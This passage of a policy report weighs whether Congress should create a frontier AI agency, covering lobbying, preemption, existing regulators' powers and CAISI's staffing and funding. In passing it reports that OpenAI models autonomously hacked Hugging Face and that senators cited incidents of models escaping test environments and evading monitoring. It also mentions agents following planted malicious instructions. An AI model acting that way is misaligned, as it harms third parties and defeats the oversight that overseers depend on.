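OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Meta reported about $26 million in 2025, though it lobbies on many subjects besides AI. Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

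This money explains the years since 2025 better than it explains the Senate's first effort. In 2023 OpenAI's lobbying budget was tiny by Washington standards, and both OpenAI and Microsoft were publicly asking for a license. If the industry's wishes had decided the matter, its two most prominent companies would have gotten the agency they wanted. Other parts of the industry disagreed. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm, attended the second forum.

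Lobbyists also find it easier to stop a bill than to pass one. A company that wants an agency has to persuade both chambers and the president, but an opponent may need to persuade only one committee chair. The more committees a bill has to go through, the more chances companies have to block it by spending money on lobbying.

### Preemption

The parties disagree most sharply about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Republican leaders generally want Congress to preempt state AI laws, and most Democrats will not agree without strong federal rules in return. A Republican sponsor of an agency bill needs a preemption clause to win over colleagues who dislike regulation, but the clause drives away Democrats who favor the agency.

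The conflict grew after the roadmap. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Two months later Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, released a "light-touch" plan that could override state rules, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). That November, House members wrote a letter objecting to any attempt to revive the ban through the annual defense bill (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025).

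Obernolte's draft, which he wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. The House Democrats' AI commission refused to support it, as did the AFL-CIO, the ACLU and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Scalise supported preemption but did not say for how long. Roll Call reported in September 2026 that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding the states if the federal standard is too weak. She has asked for independent testing and "real safeguards", which suggests that she might vote for some preemption if the bill created a strong enough agency.

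Disagreement over whether federal law should override state AI laws is probably the best single explanation for why Congress has not created an agency since 2025. Members of both parties want federal rules, but they disagree about what each side should give up to get them. This explanation works less well for 2023 and early 2024, when few states had passed laws on frontier AI, so there was less to override.

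### China and the missing disaster

Republican leaders most readily cite fear of China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that AI companies could "self-regulate" and that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China. He was responding to a demand for a pause, which an agency would not have to impose. Some Democrats want both to compete with China and to regulate AI. *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026) describes the Colorado senator as wanting to race China while regulating frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes.

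New regulators have often followed disasters. The 1938 drug law came after a mass poisoning, and the homeland security department came after a terrorist attack. AI has not caused a comparable loss of life, but it has caused alarming cyberattacks, including one on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Hawley wrote to Altman about a Senate disaster management subcommittee's planned investigation of OpenAI's role. IAPP still judged that the chance of an AI safety law before the November election might be remote.

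A disaster would draw Congress's attention and make delay embarrassing, as it did in 2002. But it would not settle what the agency should do, and Congress, in a hurry, might design the agency only to prevent a similar disaster. Voters may provide some of the same pressure. Hickok and Rotenberg cite an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Much of that concern is local, however. In the same poll, 76 percent opposed a new data center in their community, and Congress could respond to them with a law on electricity bills that does not regulate frontier models.

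### The 2026 dispute over a select committee

Democrats will take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Several Democrats have concluded that the committee system is part of the problem. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called in September for a bipartisan select committee on AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wants one that has subpoena power and must produce "actionable legislative recommendations" (Office of Sen. Ruben Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*).

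The idea then became part of a leadership contest. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland announced on November 12 that he would challenge Schumer for majority leader. A week later, Hickenlooper wrote to both men, asking for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" and suggesting a select committee that could "complement" the existing ones (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026). By the next day, Senate Democrats were openly debating how to act quickly, according to the Associated Press article *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

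Van Hollen replied with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee of both chambers. He would also advance existing bipartisan bills, give the current committees a larger oversight role, and revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until 1995 (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). "The Senate moves like a glacier," Van Hollen said. Schumer's spokesperson answered that the leader had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on comprehensive legislation. Schumer took a similar approach in 2024, but this time he is involving the chairs before the plan is public.

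Cruz has objected to a select committee, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, has raised questions about one. The Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz has chaired since 2025, would lose the most jurisdiction if another panel took over AI bills. A Democrat will chair Commerce from January, so the incoming majority also has reason to hesitate over creating a select committee.

A select committee can hold hearings, hire experts and, if the Senate allows it, issue subpoenas. The resolution that creates it determines whether it can also write law. The Senate gave its Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1976, the power to send bills to the floor, but its Special Committee on Aging can only study problems and make recommendations. Gallego's committee, as he describes it, would be closer to the Aging committee, and so would any committee that only complemented the existing ones. Members of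 such a committee could draft an agency bill, but the parliamentarian could refer it to the Commerce Committee rather than back to them.

The House committee of 2002 shows that a temporary panel can do more if leaders give it the authority to write the final text. That would take power from the committee chairs whose votes are needed to pass the resolution. A joint committee would also need the House's agreement, and most joint committees today cannot send bills to the floor. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could do so, and from 1946 it controlled nearly all nuclear legislation. Congress abolished it in 1977, after critics had complained for years that it promoted the industry it was supposed to oversee.

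Giella cites a count in which 16 Democratic senators supported Schumer, six supported Van Hollen, three opposed Schumer without choosing a candidate, and about 31 were undecided or had not made their choice clear. Whoever wins will lead at most 56 senators, by Hickenlooper's estimate. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so an agency bill would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 votes in a full Senate and a two-thirds vote in the House.

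## Relying on existing regulators instead

Many opponents of a new AI agency want the existing federal regulators of banks, employers, hospitals and airlines to oversee AI in their own fields. Like IBM's 2023 plan, this approach suits a program with one task better than a general model that can break into computers. Most of the agencies' powers over such break-ins apply to attackers and their likely targets, and few apply to the model before its release.

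### The case for sector regulators

Suppose a bank uses a model to score mortgage applicants. The model harms nobody until the bank rejects an applicant for a bad reason, and officials who know lending are best placed to judge that reason. Congress outlawed discrimination in lending in the 1970s, and the law applies whether a person or a program makes the decision.

If a bank's loan officer relied on a scoring program, a separate AI agency would have to judge the program while the bank's regulator judged the officer. *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation*, a 2023 Brookings paper by Alex Engler, argues that nobody can separate the human and algorithmic parts of such decisions, so the two regulators would constantly interfere with each other's work. The new agency would also lack the existing regulator's knowledge of the field. As software took over more decisions, work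 would shift from existing regulators to the new agency.

The legal argument for relying on existing regulators comes from four enforcement agencies. In *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* (Chopra, Clarke and colleagues, April 2023), the heads of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the FTC pledged to apply their current powers to AI. EPIC, a privacy group, quotes their central claim that "existing legal authorities apply to the use of automated systems" in its summary, *Key U.S. Enforcement Agencies Commit to Enforcement of Existing Laws* (2023). Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, said in the CFPB's announcement (2023), "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books."

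The CFPB had already shown how this could work. Lenders must tell applicants why they were rejected, and in May 2022 the bureau warned that using a model too complex to explain did not excuse a lender from this duty. The bureau needed neither a new statute nor experts on training frontier models to do this.

Business groups argue that Congress should rely on existing laws first. In written testimony to a House subcommittee on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Marty Durbin (2026) said that rules should be "focused on intended use" and that Congress should add new ones only for harms that existing law doesn't remedy. His example of such a rule was the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which made it a crime to distribute intimate deepfakes of people without their consent.

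The White House also advised in March 2026 that "Congress should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", which R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* quotes with approval. Adam Thierer of R Street argues that America went through the digital revolution without "a Federal Internet Agency or National Software Bureau", and R Street Institute's *We absolutely do not need an FDA for AI* repeats the argument. The comparison suits ordinary AI products better than frontier models, which raise a concern that web browsers did not raise in the 1990s, that they might help an amateur make a pathogen.

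### What became of the 2023 pledge

The laws behind the joint statement are mostly still in force, but the Trump administration has changed how the agencies use them. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents. *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, from America's Credit Unions, lists among them the guidance on explaining credit decisions made by complex algorithms. Lenders still have to give reasons for refusing credit, but the bureau no longer tells them how that duty applies when they use a model.

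A month earlier, Trump had ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which can be brought without proof of intent when a practice harms one group more than another. This matters a great deal for AI because a hiring program has no intentions and its maker rarely wants it to discriminate.

The FTC's main retreat concerned Rytr, a small company whose AI writing tool could produce customer reviews. In 2024 the commission accused Rytr of giving people the means to deceive consumers and banned it from offering a review-writing service. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, the FTC was later to review its past orders for any that burdened AI innovation. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* notes that the plan also covered investigations begun under Biden. On December 22, 2025, the commission canceled the ban, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back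 Innovation* (2025).

The reasoning in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* applies beyond fake reviews. The commission listed three situations in which courts have held a supplier responsible for a customer's deception: the supplier wrote the deceptive material, the product was deceptive by nature, or the supplier knew or had reason to know what the customer would do. Rytr fit none of these, because its tool had honest uses and the complaint did not show that anyone had published a false review. The commission said the theory behind the ban would also condemn the makers of "pencils, paper, printers". The FTC still intends to pursue companies that lie about what their AI can do, citing its case against DoNotPay.

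These reversals are a weak argument for a new agency, because since *Trump v. Slaughter* a president could redirect an AI commission almost as easily as an existing regulator. The reversals do count against the claim that existing laws are enough, since those laws protect people only to the extent that someone enforces them.

### Engler's plan to spread new powers across agencies

In *Proposing the CASC*, Engler (2023) accepted that sector regulators were right for the work but thought they lacked the tools. The EEOC, for instance, cannot directly enforce the law against a vendor that develops and sells a discriminatory hiring program. Engler asked Congress to give about 15 agencies two new powers.

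The first is an administrative subpoena, an order for evidence that an agency can issue itself. Agencies could use it to obtain data, code and models, and to interview the people who built or used a system. The second is the power to give a type of program a Critical Algorithmic System Classification (CASC), which would let the agency write binding rules for such programs.

Take programs that screen résumés. The EEOC would first subpoena the vendors to learn how the programs work. To designate them, it would then have to show:

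- that they put something important at risk, such as fair access to jobs;
- that they affect a large number of people, or more than 25 percent of a particular group, such as one occupation;
- that they influence a process the EEOC already regulates.

It could then require, for example, that the programs meet an accuracy standard or that applicants can correct their data. No other agency could regulate the same programs in this way. A vendor with a new kind of product would be exempt until the product reached enough people, which would protect startups.

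The Brookings paper acknowledges that each rule could take years, that rules would always trail behind new kinds of software, and that the plan does nothing about the agencies' shortage of technical staff. The plan also does little to address frontier risks, which it was not designed for. It covers decisions about people such as applicants and patients, so it would not apply to a model that helps someone break into a hospital's network. Engler's list of agencies leaves out the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and the main civilian cyber agency.

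### A test case: a model that can break into software

Suppose a company is about to release a general-purpose model intended for programmers and security teams. Its own tests show that the model can find unknown flaws in common software and write code to exploit them. A rule based only on intended use would class the model as a helpful product, even though criminals could use it to find the same flaws.

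The table shows what the main agencies could do about it. CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security.

| Agency | Before release | After release | After an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Demand written answers; sue over a false safety claim | Sue if the product is unfair to consumers | Seek an order against the developer, usually with no fine for a first offense |
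| CISA | Receive warnings that others choose to share | Order civilian federal agencies to fix flaws; help others that ask | Help victims recover |
| Bank regulators | Make banks improve their defenses; examine services that a developer provides to banks | The same | Collect reports; penalize banks with poor security |
| Food and Drug Administration | Refuse a new medical device with weak security | Press device makers to fix flaws | Seek a recall of the device |
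| Justice Department | Nothing, unless someone is already committing a crime | Prosecute users who attempt break-ins | Prosecute the attackers |

None of these agencies can order a test of the model before release or postpone the release because the model is dangerous. The FTC comes closest. It can make a company answer detailed questions even if it suspects no violation, as it did in September 2025 when it questioned seven companies about companion chatbots. But companies usually get several weeks to reply, and by then this model would be on the market. The FTC could go to court sooner if the company advertised the model as useless to hackers when its own tests showed otherwise. A company that made no such claim would not face that suit.

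Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, looked for a statute that would let the president compel a review. They quickly dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, and found no clear basis in the Defense Production Act. The government therefore needs companies to agree to a review. Under the June 2026 order, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a company may submit a model up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners. The exception is export control, which the administration has used, but it covers access by foreigners rather than safety in general.

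After a model is released, the FTC could argue that selling it is an unfair practice. It would have to show that the model causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. The last would be hard to show because security teams would be using the same model to repair software. If the FTC instead held the developer responsible for its customers' conduct, it would have to prove, under its own reasoning in the Rytr case, that the developer knew or had reason to know what the customers were doing. That might be possible if customers used the model on the developer's servers, where the developer can see their requests, but it would be nearly impossible if the developer had published the weights.

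Ball and Frazier suggest that CISA could also draw on the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help companies and local governments find and fix their weaknesses. CISA would first need a finding that a "specific significant incident" was likely to occur imminently. They think the mass release of such a model would probably qualify. The word "specific" makes this doubtful, since a release raises the risk of many attacks rather than any particular one. CISA had also lost roughly a third of its staff by mid-2025.

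Sector regulators are most useful at this stage because they can make likely targets harder to attack. A bank that has fixed its software is safer from attacks using any model, including Chinese models that American licensing would not stop. But many potential victims have no regulator that checks their software. Ball and Frazier mention small businesses and nonprofits that lack the skills to protect themselves.

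Suppose a criminal uses a frontier AI model to steal patient records from a hospital. The Justice Department can prosecute the thief if it can find and arrest him. It would struggle to prosecute the model's developer, because the main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally break into a computer. The Department of Health and Human Services could penalize the hospital for protecting the records badly, even though the hospital was a victim and the developer would owe the government nothing.

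Several agencies can act against someone after an attack, so Representative Lori Trahan overstated the gap when she said that "No federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong" (quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*). Her statement is nearly true of action against the developer, and of the weeks when intervention would do the most good.

### Why agencies cannot simply stretch old statutes

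An agency without the right power can try to find it in an old law. Two Supreme Court doctrines now make this risky.

Under a 1984 decision known as *Chevron*, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even when the judges would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. In that case, herring fishermen objected to paying for the government observers on their boats, which a federal agency believed a 1976 fisheries law allowed it to require. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find the agency's view persuasive, and they must respect any discretion Congress has given it, but they no longer defer to the agency merely because the text is unclear.

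The major questions doctrine applies when an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a little-used part of the Clean Air Act to move the country's electricity generation away from coal. The Supreme Court required "clear congressional authorization" and found none. In February 2026 the Court also rejected Trump's use of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on this doctrine.

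If the FTC declared that releasing a powerful model without a government test was an "unfair" practice, the rule would very likely fail in court. The court would interpret "unfair" for itself and would not be bound by the FTC's opinion. It would also see that the FTC was using a general consumer law to claim control over the main products of some of the world's richest companies, a power the commission had never used.

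Both doctrines matter only when someone sues, and an order can take effect long before a court rules. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). But it is a stretch to treat a customer's use of a model as a "release" of technology under the export rules, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in the Harvard Law Review.

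The doctrines also don't limit powers that a statute clearly grants. A bank regulator, for example, can still enforce lending law against a bank that uses AI. A new AI agency would be restricted just as much as existing regulators if Congress gave it a vague statute, so the doctrines are a reason to write explicit legislation whichever agency receives the power.

### Amending the statutes, and what that would miss

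Supporters of sector regulators can reply that Congress should fill the gaps one at a time. Congress did this in December 2022, when it added a section to the drug and device law that requires makers of internet-connected medical devices to plan for security flaws. The Food and Drug Administration began enforcing it the following year. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet.

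In the test case, Congress could let CISA demand access to the model a month before release and let the FTC impose fines for a first offense. Both agencies already have lawyers and investigators. These amendments would also threaten the jurisdiction of fewer committees than a new agency would, and Congress could pass one even if the others stalled.

A sector regulator's work begins when someone in its sector uses a product, but some of the dangers arise earlier. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a review of that summer by the law firm Spencer Fane, describes a company's models hacking a third party autonomously. This could happen without any bank, hospital or employer using the models, so no sector regulator had a reason to inspect them beforehand. The consumer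 group Public Citizen wrote to Congress asking it to examine whether the development and testing of frontier systems need independent oversight.

Giving every regulator the power to examine models would also be wasteful. If each of the 15 or so agencies on Engler's list hired ten specialists, about 150 people would examine the products of roughly five companies, often for the same flaws. The complaint about duplication would then apply to the existing agencies. It would make more sense for one team to test each model and send its findings to all the regulators.

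That team could belong to an existing department, as in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, so a single examiner would not require a new agency. But relying on one means giving up the idea that each regulator can handle AI in its own field. The administration has partly accepted this. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models, but does not say that one of them should be in charge. The June order then divided the job of measuring models' cyber skills among the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency and CISA, as a letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026) notes.

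On October 13, 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to ask for better coordination. Rounds, a Republican, chairs the Senate's military cybersecurity subcommittee, and Clayton also leads the president's new task force on superintelligence. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*, the senators wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or otherwise behaved unexpectedly.

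They wanted a national response that combined standards, testing, auditing and AI for defense. The Commerce Department's testing center would need enough money and expertise to keep up with new models, and it would share the testing with the Energy Department's laboratories and qualified outsiders. The government would understand much better what frontier models can do, but the tests would still be voluntary.

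## Hiring the experts: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Commerce Department's testing center is the closest thing the United States has to a frontier AI agency, so its record is the best evidence on whether a larger one could find staff. It had about $15 million to spend in 2026, and two directors left between April and July. AI companies pay far more than the federal government normally can, but pay is only part of the problem. Paying 150 evaluators the ordinary federal maximum would cost about $30 million a year, a small sum for a government, whereas steady leadership and political support have been harder to secure.

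### Three names in three years

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress never passed a law creating it. The Commerce Department relied on NIST's general authority to do research and write voluntary standards, so a commerce secretary can rename the institute, redirect it or close it without a vote in Congress. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and turned it toward national security risks and foreign AI, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

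OpenAI and Anthropic signed the center's first testing agreements in August 2024. By the end of that year, the center had tested a model from each company with its British counterpart and published the results. Under Trump, its published work turned to Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The latest assessment listed on the center's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is of GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026.

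Ten days after that release, Senator Ted Budd sent two White House officials a letter about reports that the center had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had stopped publishing them by November. This matters more for the center than for a regulator, because publicity is almost the only influence the center has over developers.

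Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025. In April 2026 the department hired Collin Burns, who left in less than a week. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026) noted that nobody gave a reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The center still had no permanent director in November.

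It is also unclear who manages the staff. Around April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage the center with him. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News found critics who feared that politics would influence the center's findings, and others who thought being closer to the president might bring it more money.

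The center has had little money so far. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Britain's AI Security Institute gets about eight times as much. IFP puts the center's annual funding at $15 million, which includes a year's share of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overhead. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if the center bought no computing time and hired no contractors.

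IFP estimates that a basic version of the center would need $26 million a year, and one able to do everything Trump's AI Action Plan assigns it would need $84 million. The president's budget for fiscal 2027 asked for $27 million, but officials prepared that request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview.

### The bill to write the center into law

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee* describes a similar bill that Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu sponsored in 2024. The 2026 bill would rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name, and restore the abbreviation CAISI.

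Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would sign voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for cyberattack capabilities and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The center would have 180 days to define which systems it covers. The director could publish an evaluation or keep it private, and would have no regulatory or enforcement power. This section of the amendment would expire after five years.

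The bill authorizes $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. Obernolte himself called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, also wanted more money but worried that a higher figure would hurt the bill's chances. The committee still added to the center's work. It adopted amendments on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and tracking of AI systems that do AI research, according to its record of the meeting. Obernolte's separate draft with Lori Trahan would provide $300 million over three years, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

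A clause in the bill would bar federal, state and local governments from using information a company gave the center as a basis for regulating that company's related activities. If a developer's files showed that a safeguard had failed, the center could know this, but an enforcement agency could not act on the files. The clause makes sense for a voluntary program, since companies would otherwise share less. But Congress would have to change it before giving the center regulatory powers. The bill lapses in early January unless it becomes law first.

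### Federal pay and its exceptions

To test a frontier model, IFP explains, evaluators have to experiment with the software around it to find out what it can do at its best. They then read hundreds of pages of its output to check whether it really solved a problem or the test was faulty. Few people are good at this, and most of them could work for an AI company.

The General Schedule, a grid of 15 grades with ten steps each, sets the salaries of most federal professionals. The highest base salary in 2026 is $164,301, according to the Federal Register's *Adjustments of Certain Rates of Pay* (2025). Employees in expensive cities get an addition, but the law caps the total at $197,200. In the San Francisco area, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, the addition is 46.34 percent. That would raise the top salary to about $240,400, but because of the cap, everyone there at or above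 the third step of the top grade earns $197,200. A newly promoted expert may therefore earn the same as a veteran.

Congress has allowed several exceptions for scarce skills, and the House bill would add one.

| Pay rule | Highest salary in 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| General Schedule | $197,200 | The cap on total pay |
| Senior scientific posts | $228,000 | The agency needs a certified system for appraising staff |
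| Critical position pay | $253,100, or more with special approval | 800 posts in the whole government |
| House Science Committee's bill | $292,300, the vice president's official rate | 15 people at the center |

Critical position pay offers the most room to raise salaries, but agencies rarely use it. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal personnel policy, had authorized it for 65 posts in 2025, but only 25 people received it, according to OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026). That rule, issued in August 2026, lets OPM's director approve salaries above $253,100 without getting the president's approval each time. Trump had already set aside up to 400 of the 800 available posts for people who manage national security investments, at salaries of up to $400,000. An AI agency that wanted critical position pay for 150 evaluators would need more than a third of the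 remaining posts.

### Delays, clearances and conflicts of interest

An agency usually has to advertise a job publicly and check that applicants are eligible, steps that the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* describes. In fiscal 2024 the average federal hire took 101 days, and OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* set a target of 80 days. Someone who applied to the center on Chris Fall's first day could easily have started work after he left. Agencies can move faster for some AI jobs, because in December 2023 OPM let them hire certain specialists directly, without the usual ranking of candidates.

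Anyone who tests models against secret weapons data also needs a security clearance. A top-secret clearance took around eight months on average in 2024, although an agency can grant an interim one sooner. The center leads unclassified evaluations, so a new employee can do useful work while waiting. The citizenship rules are harder to work around. Foreign citizens, who include many of the best AI researchers in the United States, ordinarily cannot hold a clearance or take a permanent civil service job.

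Conflict-of-interest law can make it harder to hire the people with the most relevant experience. It is a crime for federal employees to work on a matter that affects their own or a spouse's finances. Small holdings in listed companies, generally up to $15,000, are exempt, but a researcher from a frontier developer may own stock worth millions. Officials who have to sell can postpone the capital gains tax, but this does not help researchers who would forfeit their shares by leaving the company, or who hold private-company shares that they are not allowed to sell.

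Temporary appointments avoid some of these difficulties. An agency can hire someone for a fixed term, often up to four years, or borrow a scientist from a university or nonprofit. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also lists guest researcher arrangements. Kratsios told the House Science Committee in July that he wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. A short tour suits a researcher who doesn't want a government career, but the agency is always training replacements, and people move between government and industry more often.

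### What 150 evaluators would cost

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would lead its testing for catastrophic risks, at a salary of $555,000 plus stock. This was a senior job, so most evaluators would get a lower salary, but the $555,000 excludes the stock, which can be worth more than the salary. The table multiplies several salaries by 150.

| Salary per person | Source of the figure | Yearly salaries for 150 people |
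|---|---|---|
| $197,200 | General Schedule cap | $29.6 million |
| $253,100 | Normal limit for critical position pay | $38.0 million |
| $292,300 | Limit in the House Science Committee's bill | $43.8 million |
| $400,000 | Limit for national security investment staff | $60.0 million |
| $555,000 | OpenAI's advertisement | $83.3 million |

By IFP's method, benefits and overhead would add about 80 percent to the figure in the first row, for a total of $53 million. That is more than five times what Congress gave the center in 2026. Even the amount authorized in the House bill would pay for only 56 people once benefits and overhead are included.

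Raising all 150 from the ordinary cap to $400,000 would cost another $30 million a year in salaries. That would be easy to justify if it prevented a single bad evaluation from letting a dangerous model through, since the damage could be many times greater. They would still earn $155,000 less than OpenAI's advertised salary, before stock. Some researchers would accept that for a few years, but hardly any would if their employer might dismiss its next director within a week. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill, which offered 150 percent of base pay in many positions, would have narrowed the gap less. Only a body outside the federal pay scale, such as an industry-funded regulator, could try to match the companies' pay.

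### Two hiring drives and a large cut

President Biden's October 2023 executive order started a government-wide "AI talent surge". By July 2024, the White House reported that agencies had hired more than 200 people. The Department of Homeland Security aimed to recruit 50 for an AI Corps. Most of the new staff were hired to help agencies use AI in their own work, such as processing claims or finding fraud, and few had trained or tested a frontier model.

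The federal workforce then shrank in 2025, when about 317,000 employees left and 68,000 joined, according to FEDmanager's *Federal Workforce Cuts Beating Administration Goals; Agencies to Review Senior Executive Staffing*. OPM says that more than 90 percent of the departures came through voluntary programs and natural attrition. But recent AI recruits were unusually exposed because the dismissals of February 2025 targeted employees still on probation, whom agencies can remove most easily. Potential applicants will remember that a specialist who took a pay cut to join in 2024 could have been out of work within a year.

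In December 2025 the administration began recruiting again through Tech Force, a program to hire about 1,000 technologists for terms of roughly two years. In June, Kupor (2026) reported in *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* that the program had hired about 200 people for more than 20 agencies, an average of at most ten per agency. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, has reason to present the program well, but he mentioned only one recruit who had come directly from a partner company.

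Recruits on leave from such companies keep their deferred compensation, typically stock they have not yet fully earned. This removes a large obstacle to recruiting and does no harm when an engineer is repairing a payments system, but it would create a serious conflict of interest for someone testing frontier models. Barring an evaluator with OpenAI stock from testing OpenAI's models would not fully solve the problem, since a bad result for Anthropic may help OpenAI.

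Both drives found about 200 people in well under a year, so the government can fill 150 posts if it counts technologists of every kind. Neither drive has shown that the government can attract that many specialists in frontier models.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

An agency that lacks experts may keep approving products by letting companies do more of the checking, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did with the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software relied on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

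The FAA had long allowed manufacturers' employees to certify parts of a plane on its behalf. Since 2009 Boeing had chosen which of its employees did this work. At the time of the MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees were doing it, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had handed Boeing 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans. That year Boeing changed the software to push the nose down harder and at lower speeds, and key FAA engineers did not learn of the change. In an internal Boeing survey that year, 39 percent of the employees doing certification work reported undue pressure.

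Staffing was only one of the causes. Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software. A bigger office might also have been deceived, but it would have had more engineers with time to ask how the software worked, and they would have depended less on Boeing to tell them what had changed.

The FAA could not simply take the work back. Its acting head told senators in March 2019 that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Frontier AI has only about five American developers, so a government could afford to do much more of the testing itself. If it doesn't, it will end up relying on companies to do the work, as the FAA did. The Romney group's 2024 bill comes close to this arrangement, with a small review office and tests that developers would run themselves.

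### Mission, better pay or outside testers

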